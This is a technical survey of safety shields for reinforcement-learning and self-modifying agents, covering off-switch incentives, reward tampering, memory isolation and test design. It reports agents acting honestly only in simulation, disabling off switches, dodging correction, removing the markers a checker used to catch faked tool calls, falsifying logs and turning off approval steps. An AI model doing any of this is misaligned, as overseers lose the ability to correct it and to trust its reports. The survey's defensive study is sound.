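Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which a supervisor checks the agent by simulation. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and with probability 0.1 it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is in reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces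 the real action with "abort", which carries a penalty of 3.

The other two tests are small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the agent's path. Drinking it gives a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's choices.

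| Algorithm | Where it works | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

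Given the payoffs, a fully honest agent would average a reward of 1.8. In the first test, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. In the off-switch test, individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

Q-learning keeps choosing "exploit", which loses it 3 points, because it records the −3 under "abort", the action executed when the supervisor intervenes. It updates the entry for "exploit" only when exploiting succeeds. Exploiting occasionally succeeded because random exploration made the simulated action something other than "exploit" about once in 15 times, and each success moved the entry towards 3.

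Evolution strategies found the policy that earns the most reward, which behaves well in the simulation but exploits the flaw in the reward when it runs in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor catches their agents every time, which makes the flaw obvious.

Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues ran into the same problem. The agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter trained to block its bad actions.

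### A corridor with an off switch

The four-cell corridor illustrates what these results mean for a shield. Suppose the designers computed the shield from position alone, so it blocks the agent from entering cell 3 but lets it press the shield's off switch in cell 1. The agent starts in cell 1. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 10, entering cell 0 gives a reward of 5, and either one ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

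An agent that ignores overrides compares three plans:

- Go right twice: 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Press the switch, then go right twice: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.
- Go left: 5.

The agent goes right and never presses the switch, because for this agent pressing only wastes a step. In cell 2 it tries to go right again, but the shield makes it stay. It repeats the attempt forever and earns nothing, although it could have earned 5.

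An agent that accounts for overrides assigns no value to entering cell 3 while the shield is on. It values pressing at 8.1 and going left at 5, so it presses.

The second agent has a reason to press only because the reward conflicts with the safety rule. If the reward for entering cell 3 were x, pressing would be worth 0.81x, which exceeds 5 only when x is above about 6.2. Designers who know about the conflict can lower x. But a shield with a coarse abstraction also blocks harmless, useful actions, and each one creates a similar conflict that nobody intended.

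### What the learner should record for a blocked action

Whether a real learner behaves like the first agent or the second depends on what it records when the shield replaces its proposed action. When a post-shield does this, the learner can update on the executed action as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues describe how the learner can also either punish the proposed action with a negative reward or credit it with the reward that followed the substitute. The algorithms of Langlois and Everitt record nothing for the proposed action.

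Neither paper tests these options alongside an off switch, so the comparison is an inference from their definitions. Suppose a Q-learner in the corridor observes its position and whether the shield is on, and the shield replaces "right" in cell 2 with "stay".

| Record for "right" in cell 2 with the shield on | Value of that move | Values in cell 1: left, right, press | Choice in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
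| Nothing, and the entry started at 10 | 10 | 5, 9, 8.1 | Right |
| Nothing, and the entry started at 0 | 0 | 5, 6.56, 8.1 | Press |
| The reward that followed | 6.56 | 5, 6.56, 8.1 | Press |
| A punishment of 1 | 5.56 | 5, 6.56, 8.1 | Press |

(The value 6.56 for going right in cell 1 comes from going right, coming back and then pressing.)

If the learning rule credits the action the agent proposed, the agent has a reason to remove the shield. It learns the override as part of the environment, so "right" in cell 2 is an action that leads nowhere. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about whisky. Even Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it picked instead of the one the environment executed. A learner that finds the best policy for the shield and the environment together will use an off switch whenever doing so increases its reward.

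Punishment also gives the agent a reason to press, sometimes when crediting would not. Suppose the shield's substitutes earn as much as the blocked actions would have. The learner then loses nothing from the shield under crediting, but may lose a lot under punishment. If random exploration triggers an override every 20 steps and each override carries a 10-point penalty, a Sarsa learner, whose values include the effects of its own exploration, loses an average of half a point per step until the shield is gone. A Q-learner that can tell which actions are forbidden avoids this loss by proposing permitted ones, so the punishment gives it no added reason to press.

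The punishment has this effect only if it stops when the shield does. A separate program could punish the agent every time it enters cell 3, whether or not the shield is running. In the corridor, a punishment of 4 would reduce the reward for cell 3 to 6 and make going left the best plan.

Recording nothing comes closest to the agent that ignores overrides, but the table shows that it isn't enough. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt warn that random exploration doesn't guarantee this when something overrides the actions, and a strict shield makes it impossible. With the shield on, the entry for "right" in cell 2 never receives an update, so it keeps its starting value, which the programmer may have picked without much thought. The learner's choice in cell 1 depends on that value, and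 it presses if the value is below 9.

Hiding the shield's status from the learner changes the result because the table then has only one entry for "right" in cell 2. During exploration the agent sometimes presses the switch by chance, walks into cell 3 and earns 10, and this entry also applies when the shield is on. The learned values in cell 1 are 5, 9 and 8.1, so the finished policy doesn't press the switch. But the agent had to break the safety rule during training to learn this, which is acceptable only in a simulation. Hiding the status may also conflict with Alshiekh and colleagues' requirement that the learner receive the shield's state as input.

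A preemptive shield leaves no blocked proposals to record. If the learner also takes its maximum over only the permitted actions, its values reflect the shield from the start, and it presses for 8.1.

The evidence on learning performance favors crediting. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions at each step and received no punishment for blocked ones. None of their tasks had an off switch, so the experiments don't show what that agent would have done with one.

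These results may not carry over to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are commonly used to train language models. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a choice among three options that pay 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favours options the policy is unlikely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the first option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to pick mostly the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its picks almost evenly between the first two options and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave explaining its behaviour precisely to future work.

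However, if the training code credits each proposal with everything that followed, the shield is again just part of the environment. A policy-gradient method then moves towards whatever gets the most reward in the shielded environment, so it should have the same incentive to press the switch as a Q-learner that credits proposals. This too is an inference.

### When an agent gains by changing its reward code

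An agent can also increase its reward by changing what it is rewarded for. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with a node for each decision, reward and relevant fact about the world, and arrows for causal influence. An agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward.

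In such a diagram, influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The method can therefore rule out a motive in a design, but it cannot confirm one, because the influence along a path may be zero or may lower the reward.

An ordinary reinforcement learner's actions can affect its later rewards by changing the reward code. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial code rewards rocks. The code is corrected if the agent passes the user, who stands on the direct route. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best policy for an ordinary learner is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

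One remedy, which goes back to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, is to have the agent judge all its future plans by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions. A "TI-considering" agent takes into account that a later change to the reward code would change its own later behaviour. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would go on pursuing its present reward. (TI stands for time inconsistency.)

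A small example shows how the three designs differ. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for useful work, which totals 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. It can instead use one step, without reward, to change the code so that every later step gives a reward of 10 for standing still.

- The ordinary learner values the change at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and makes it.
- The TI-considering agent predicts that it would then stand still. Its current reward function gives this a value of 0, so it refuses.
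- The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it would carry on working and values the change at 0.9 × 10 = 9. It refuses only because the change costs a step, and would be indifferent if the change were free.

The TI-considering agent also has a reason to refuse legitimate corrections. On the grid, it walks around the user to keep its faulty reward and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route, where the user corrects its code, and then gathers diamonds as intended.

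These conclusions assume that the reward code is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward code. For the TI-considering agent, the code must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change the code to learn something from the user's reaction.

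The privacy assumption explains why this remedy doesn't protect a shield. A shield affects the world directly because it determines which action the environment executes, so the diagram has a path from pressing the switch, through the shield and the executed action, to the reward. An agent in the corridor that judges actions by its current reward function, and would never touch its reward code, still gets 8.1 for pressing the switch and 5 for going left. Everitt and colleagues don't discuss shields, but this follows from their criterion and the payoffs.

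Two other designs let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. A direct learner treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. On the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible. The direct learner depends on a correct model of how feedback relates to what the user wants, which the designers must supply because the agent never observes the intended reward. A counterfactual agent pursues the reward function it would have had if a fixed, harmless policy had chosen its actions. Both agents may still have a motive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation of the user as an undesirable way to get it.

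### When an agent gains by deceiving its reward code

The reward code can stay intact while its inputs become false. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In their diagram, the path in this case runs from the action through the link between the world and the sensor.

If the agent and the reward code share a sensor, false readings deprive the agent of information it may need. Giving the reward code a separate sensor provides the designers with a second reading to compare, but it also lets the agent corrupt that sensor without affecting its own readings.

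The paper considers two remedies. In principle, a reward function that depends on the whole history of observations and actions can reward only those histories in which the agent did the task properly. Such a function always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, but rewarding a single known policy is pointless because the designers could install that policy directly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes the more practical remedy, which is to compute the reward from the agent's learned model of the world. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which doesn't change a viewer's beliefs about the real world. A car that has tampered with its own GPS still has a model in which it is parked somewhere else, so it gets no reward.

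This works only if the reward code can interpret the agent's model correctly and observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent might then also have an incentive to change or preserve its model, and TI-considering and TI-ignoring designs differ here in the same way as before.

### Ideal agents that accept harmful changes

In an earlier paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) examined whether even perfect reasoners would damage themselves. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent very high reward if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat one default action.

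As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, an agent that maximises reward accepts the offer because no other action gives as much reward. If it is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little reward and can't recover. Suppose the agent now receives a reward of 0.6 per step, which totals 6 with a discount factor of 0.9. A genuine offer would give 1 per step for ever, which totals 10, and a false offer would give nothing. The agent then accepts whenever it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

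In the companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave the same four kinds of agent a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's observations before they arrive. They argue that three of the four will use it. The box is the better choice for a reward seeker if the probability that it exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the agent's average reward without the box. At r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. A goal seeker uses the box if it offers a shorter route to the observations that count as success. For example, when the box takes 10 steps and the route without it takes 13, the agent uses the box if the probability that it exists exceeds 1/8.

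The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent can fake rewards but can't surprise itself with observations it has made up. The 2011 version, however, could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program as well. Under simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code. It can set its reward to the maximum at every step, so only a change to its program can still lower its reward. An administrator who wanted to repair such an agent would be a threat to it. Ring and Orseau write their arguments about the delusion box formally, but Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

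Later results are more reassuring for some agents. Hibbard argues that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. An earlier theorem of Hibbard's showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) strengthen that theorem by defining value functions for which every optimal policy leaves the agent essentially unmodified. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

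This seems to contradict the case for TI-ignoring agents, which don't foresee those effects, but the two results concern different dangers. The 2016 theorem is about agents that damage their own ability to pursue their present goal, which foresight prevents. The 2021 analysis also counts it as a failure if an agent protects its present goal from its users, which foresight motivates it to do.

### Accidents and bad plans

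An agent without a motive to tamper can still do it by accident. In the corridor, the agent that ignores overrides avoids the switch only because pressing it wastes a step. If the switch were a plate on the floor between cells 1 and 2, the agent would step on it on its way right, turn off the shield and enter cell 3 at the next step. An agent can also press the switch while exploring. Langlois and Everitt's agents act at random 10% of the time. With four actions available, such an agent presses the switch by chance in 2.5% of the steps it spends in cell 1, so it has a 92% chance of pressing it at least once in 100 such steps. The extended game prevents both kinds of accident because it forbids the switch regardless of the agent's motives.

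Everitt and colleagues describe the same trade-off for reward code. A TI-considering agent protects the code from accidents and from changes by its users, while a TI-ignoring agent protects it from neither. Which agent is better depends on whether accidents or blocked corrections are more dangerous.

The theorems also describe perfect optimisers or the end of training, but an agent can gain access to its shield long before it optimises perfectly or finishes training. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that self-modification can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially if the agent optimises imperfectly, but not if its only flaw is inaccurate knowledge.

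Agents that ignore overrides plan badly. One gets stuck in cell 2 and earns nothing, and another drinks the whisky and then can't walk straight. Langlois and Everitt point out that no algorithm they tested did well with both the off switch and the whisky, because each either allowed for interventions in both tests or ignored them in both.

Designers can get both right by choosing which action the learner records for each kind of intervention. For a worn motor or a drunken stumble, the learner should record the action it picked, so that it learns to avoid the damage. For an override by a supervisor, it should record the action that the environment executed. This is possible whenever the intervention depends only on the state and the chosen action. A post-shield meets that condition, but a supervisor who inspects the whole policy does not. For a strict shield, designers must also get the value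 of the blocked action elsewhere, such as from a simulation without the shield, because the learner can never try it.

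## How to isolate a shield and test the isolation

An agent with no reason to tamper can still damage its shield by accident, so designers also need to put the shield where the agent cannot write to it. Computer security researchers began working on this problem around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

An expert panel assumed that some of these users would be malicious and able to run any program they liked. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presents the panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. A mechanism that implements this idea has to meet three requirements:

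- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The shield proof assumes the first two, isolation and complete mediation. The third is needed because without it nobody could know that the first two hold.

Anderson applies the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, for example to read a file. The check therefore didn't run on every access. Treating the operating system as the monitor at those moments wouldn't meet the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely.

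The third requirement covers both the shield and any other program that could change or bypass it. The water tank's shield is a table over 602 game positions, which seems small enough, but on an ordinary computer the programs that could change the table or skip the lookup include the whole operating system. The requirement is even harder to meet for a shield that takes its labels from a language model, because nobody can test such a model completely.

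### A more privileged layer

Most processors have a privileged mode and a user mode. Only privileged programs can change the page tables, which determine what memory each program can access. If the agent runs in user mode and the page tables give it no access to the shield's memory, the processor blocks its writes to that memory.

Anderson describes two ways to build on this. All users can share one secure operating system, or a small control program can give each user a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The second suits a coding agent that needs administrator rights, because the agent can install software and restart its virtual machine as often as it likes while the shield keeps running outside. Running the shield on a separate computer wired to the valve isolates it further.

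The farther a shield is from the agent, the harder its input is to interpret. A monitor outside the virtual machine receives network packets and disk writes, and it may be hard to tell which of them make up a payment. A monitor at the agent's tool calls receives the word "payment" but has to rely on what the agent declares. This hardly matters for the tank, because the only commands are "open" and "close".

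### Checks inside the agent's own program

The agent and its shield can also share one program if a check runs before every dangerous instruction. In 1993, Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced software fault isolation, which does this for memory with little overhead.

Suppose addresses have six decimal digits. The agent's data occupies addresses 500000 to 599999, and the shield occupies 200000 to 299999. Before every write, an inserted instruction replaces the first digit of the address with 5. If the agent tries to write to 234567, the write lands at 534567, in its own data. The instruction doesn't have to determine whether the write was an attack, a bug or a legitimate update. Real systems do the same thing with binary digits.

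A program could get around this by jumping past the inserted instruction straight to the write. To prevent that, the designers reserve one processor register for write addresses and make sure it always holds an address in the agent's area. A program that skips the instruction then writes to an old address in that area, which is harmless to the shield. Similar instructions keep jumps inside the agent's own code. Before the program starts, a small checker reads the finished machine code and confirms that every write and jump follows the pattern. Designers then have to trust the checker, but not the much larger compiler that inserted the instructions.

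Software fault isolation protects the shield's memory but doesn't keep the tank from overflowing. To prevent overflow, designers can insert the shield's lookup before each command to the valve, which makes the shield an inlined monitor. Schneider's prototypes worked this way, and Hamlen and colleagues' program rewriters insert the same kind of check.

An agent that writes new code while it runs needs a further safeguard, because the new code has no checks in it. The simplest rule is that memory can be writable or executable but never both, so the agent can't create machine code at all. In a more permissive design, a trusted loader runs the checker on each new piece of code before making it executable. If several parts of the program run at once, the loader must also ensure that none of them executes a mixture of old and new instructions.

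The argument for the loader is an induction, like the proof for the shield. The first version follows the pattern, and code becomes executable only if the loader accepts it, so every later version follows the pattern too. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the loader checks the form of the instructions and doesn't rely on the new version's reasoning.

The checks also have to be at a level the agent's edits don't reach. Many agents are written in Python, which runs in an interpreter. When such an agent rewrites itself, the interpreter's machine code stays the same, so fault isolation around the interpreter still works. But if a check is just a few lines in the agent's own Python files, the agent can disable it by editing those lines.

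### A verified kernel

The first two methods depend on software that may contain mistakes. Researchers have proved that the protection works for one operating system kernel, seL4. A kernel is the privileged core of an operating system, and seL4 is a very small one that provides little more than memory management, communication between programs, and access control. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the whole chain of machine-checked proofs. The proof that matters most for a shield is in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues.

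Designers first group everything in the system under labels and write a policy that lists the access each label may have to the others. For the tank, the labels could be "agent", "shield", "valve" and "request channel". The agent may send messages to the channel, the shield may receive them, and only the shield may write to the valve. To use its access, a program presents a capability, a token that the kernel stores where programs can't forge it.

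Sewell and colleagues prove two theorems about what happens when a program asks the kernel to do something:

- Integrity: every resulting change is one that the policy allows. The agent can change anything under its own label, for example, and it can deliver a message to a shield that is waiting for one.
- Authority confinement: the access rights in the system afterwards are still within the policy, so the agent can't gradually collect rights it was never meant to have.

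The second theorem allows the first to apply again at the next request, and so to any number of requests. Neither theorem depends on the agent's code. In Sewell and colleagues' example, one of the untrusted components is a copy of Linux with millions of lines of code.

The proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines of proof script. It found no behaviour that broke integrity, although an earlier proof had exposed a few access-control errors in the specification, which the team fixed. The two theorems also hold for the C code, because an existing proof shows that the code follows the specification. microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) reports that for RISC-V, an open processor design, the proofs extend to the executable program, so a compiler bug can't undermine them.

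The theorems hold only under certain conditions on access rights. According to the seL4 white paper, the security guarantees apply to a "correctly configured" system, and Sewell and colleagues left certification of the initial set-up for later work. If the policy lets the agent write to the shield's memory, the kernel will enforce that policy and allow the write.

Two of the theorem's conditions are easy to overlook. If one component can pass capabilities to another, both must have the same label, so a shield that accepts capabilities from the agent would count as part of the agent. The theorem also doesn't apply while a component with power over the others is running. In the Linux example, a small manager connects the untrusted copy to one of two networks. Because the manager has access to both networks, its own code needs a separate proof. A program that installs new versions of a shield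 would also need one.

Isolation also depends on the hardware. Between requests to the kernel, the agent's instructions run directly on the processor, so the processor must enforce the page tables. Some devices, such as network cards, can bypass the page tables through direct memory access (DMA), which lets them write to memory by themselves. An agent that controlled such a device could overwrite the shield's table without asking the kernel. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, which concerns a later proof about secrecy, names the absence of DMA as the strongest restriction on how people may configure the system. That proof also leaves out fine-grained timing, which matters if the shield has a secret key, because the time an operation takes may reveal something about the key.

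### What memory protection leaves outside

All three methods control which program can write to which memory. Anderson notes that the reference monitor also depends on working hardware and on other measures for identifying users, guarding the machine and protecting communications. A shield has three similar gaps, in its physical surroundings, its sensors and the people in charge of it. A robot arm can turn the valve directly, without writing to the shield's memory. If the level sensor gives a false reading, the kernel still delivers it. An administrator can replace the policy, and the kernel will then enforce the new one. The integrity theorem allows this because it covers only what happens under a given policy, not whether the policy is wise.

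### REALab

Experiments with learning agents show how much such gaps matter when the agent can reach its own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an early platform for studying this. Ordinary simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab removes that channel and stores the feedback in objects the agent can bump into.

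The usual object is a pair of blocks whose distance along one axis represents a number, such as the latest reward. To send a reward, the simulator moves one block, the offset block, to the right distance from the other, and the agent then reads that distance. If the agent pushes the offset block, only the next reading is wrong, but if it pushes the other block, every later reading is wrong because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the other block's old position.

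This layout makes tampering easy to measure, because the simulator has both the value it wrote and the value the agent read. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counted an episode as tampering if the two values ever differed by more than 10. In their main task, the agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode.

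| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

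The ordinary learner went to the blocks and mostly ignored the apples. The approval agents looked only one step ahead and learned from a supervisor's rating of each action, which took its long-term consequences into account. They collected apples until they happened to come close to a block, and then moved the block.

Testing a monitor only on an agent that trained without it can be misleading. The detector missed none of the episodes with tampering by such an agent, but after an agent had trained against it, 46% of episodes contained tampering that it failed to stop.

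### Decoupled approval

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. It learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the agent can work or tamper, and currently does each half the time. The supervisor's honest rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. With ordinary approval, the agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, half of all ratings are 10 too high, whichever action they are about. Working therefore gets an average rating of 6 and tampering gets 5, the same 1-point difference as with honest ratings.

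The general argument for policy gradients takes one line. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the gradient of log π(k), which is the direction that makes k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the executed action, which is independent of the query. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so only the honest part is left.

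The proof assumes that c is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise only its own ratings. In the example, suppose that tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Tampering then gets an average rating of 5 and working gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent had initially tampered only 5% of the time, the average rating for tampering would have been 0.5, which is lower than the rating for working.

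The experiments also have limits. The supervisor was a neural network trained with access to the true rewards, so its ratings were far better than a person's would be. Training took about 100 million steps. The method removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't prevent tampering, so a decoupled agent can still knock over a block on its way to an apple.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

REALab's agents could change their feedback but not their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is an improvement, whereas this system tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps an archive of versions, picks one as a parent, and has it add a feature to its own Python code. Versions with higher scores are more likely to be picked. The language model inside the agent doesn't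 change.

After 80 rewrites, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to correct a different fault in itself. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, although it had not called any tool. The agent's code added special markers to the record of each real tool call. A checking program then searched the model's ordinary text for these markers, which showed that the model was imitating a tool call. Each version received a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks.

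The run lasted 150 rewrites. Version 96 scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting reports of tool calls that had never happened. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites in its line of descent. It got this score by removing the markers the checking program looked for, which its instructions explicitly forbade, and not by solving the problem.

The checking program was intact. Zhang and colleagues had hidden it from the agent during rewrites, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when they didn't. Fidelity failed because the markers came from code the agent could edit. The sandbox the agents ran in didn't protect the markers, because a sandbox protects what is outside it and the markers were inside. A sounder design would have the program that runs the tools keep the record, out of the agent's reach.

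This is a single documented case, and it doesn't establish how often self-modifying agents do this. The model may not have meant to deceive anyone. A search that tries many rewrites and favours high scores will tend to keep a rewrite that hides failures from the scorer, whatever produced it. Under the usual selection rule, version 114 would also have been a likely parent for later versions. People found the deception because they compared the score with what the code did, and because the archive had kept every change.

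### Tampering and general loss of safety

Self-modifying agents have multiplied since then. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. An inspection before the task starts would miss these changes.

Research on the safety of these agents often measures something other than tampering. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reports that agents can become less safe after learning from harmless tasks. For example, an agent may turn a lesson that was right in one situation into a general rule. Its behaviour then gets worse even though nobody has tampered with the monitor.

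A shield works well despite that kind of decline, because its guarantee never depended on the agent's good behaviour. Suppose the tank's agent used to propose opening the valve at an unsafe level once a day and now does so ten times a day. An intact shield blocks all ten attempts. If blocked attempts drop to zero, either the agent has improved or the shield no longer receives the true level. The count alone doesn't show which, so tests need to measure the agent's proposals and the shield's integrity separately.

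*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an independent investigation of an incident during OpenAI's internal security evaluations in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified parts of their command records, always on a small scale. The investigators also found attempts to alter earlier entries but couldn't establish that any had succeeded. The paper classifies this as interference with records rather than manipulation of the evaluator.

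They also describe how small changes can add up. An agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Chen and colleagues add that blocking one bad event doesn't show that its cause is gone, and that few studies check whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning. A test of a shield should therefore continue through several rounds of self-modification.

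### What to log

The log belongs on a machine to which the agent can't write, and for each trial it should contain:

- checksums of the shield's program and table, the versions of the agent and its model, and everyone's access rights, at the start and at the end;
- each sensor reading as the sensor sent it and as the shield received it, along with a reading from a second sensor;
- each proposed action, the shield's decision, and the command that arrived at the valve;
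- each change to the configuration, with the old and new values and the person or program that requested and approved it;
- a sequence number and a time from the log's own clock.

Gertler and colleagues recommend a similar record for agents in general. Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete or wrong, so they advise recording changes where they take effect and comparing the log with independent observations. This is why several entries in the list come in pairs.

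The testers should decide before the first trial which disagreements count as failures. A gap in the sequence numbers should count as one, because otherwise an agent that stops the log for a minute would pass.

### Control runs

One control run uses the same agent without any access to the shield, as in REALab's baseline with secure rewards. That baseline "tampered" in 6% of episodes although it had nothing to gain, presumably by bumping into blocks. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate deliberate tampering from such accidents, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The comparison helps explain a failure, but accidental damage still counts as one because the damaged shield is no longer the one in the proof.

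Another control run separates the effects of self-modification from those of ordinary learning. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) does this with "fixed loops", in which the agent still learns but doesn't choose its own goals, produce its own feedback or write its own updates. The fixed-loop agent and the self-modifying agent should get the same budget, and the testers should choose the evaluation tasks.

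The testers should also damage the shield themselves. They might change one entry in a copy of the table, move the stored position, freeze a sensor and open the valve directly, then check whether the log exposes each change. Without this step, a clean result could mean that the log detects nothing. Similarly, Anderson argues that when a team tries and fails to break into a system, the only conclusion is that the state of its security is unknown.

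### How many clean trials are enough

If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of a failure, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
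| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. The testers would then need a total of 473 trials, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

Even a failure rate of 1% makes a failure more likely than not over 100 runs. The upper limit on the failure rate also assumes that the log exposes every failure. If it exposes only half of them, 300 clean trials support a limit of about 2% rather than 1%. Deliberately planted changes test how many failures the log exposes. If it exposes all of 30 planted changes, combining that result with the 300 clean trials gives a limit of about 1.4% at 95% confidence, provided the planted changes are as hard to detect as the agent's own would be.

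The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials are independent. Uesato and colleagues averaged their results over 5,000 episodes, but these came from only two training runs per method, so the averages are precise for those trained agents and much less informative about the next one. If 300 trials use 30 versions of an agent, ten trials each, and the outcome depends entirely on the version, the testers have only 30 independent trials and a limit of 9.5%.

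Retesting after each repair can also produce a pass by chance. A system with a 1% failure rate gets through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. If the team makes ten repairs that don't help and runs a new set of 300 trials after each, the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The report on the final set should therefore mention the earlier ones.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result from OpenAI in which its models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the released product's software and instructions. A limit from one set-up may therefore be badly wrong for another. The problem is worse if the agent can tell a test from real use. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, evolution strategies learned a policy that was honest only in simulation,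 and that policy would have passed almost any number of simulated trials.

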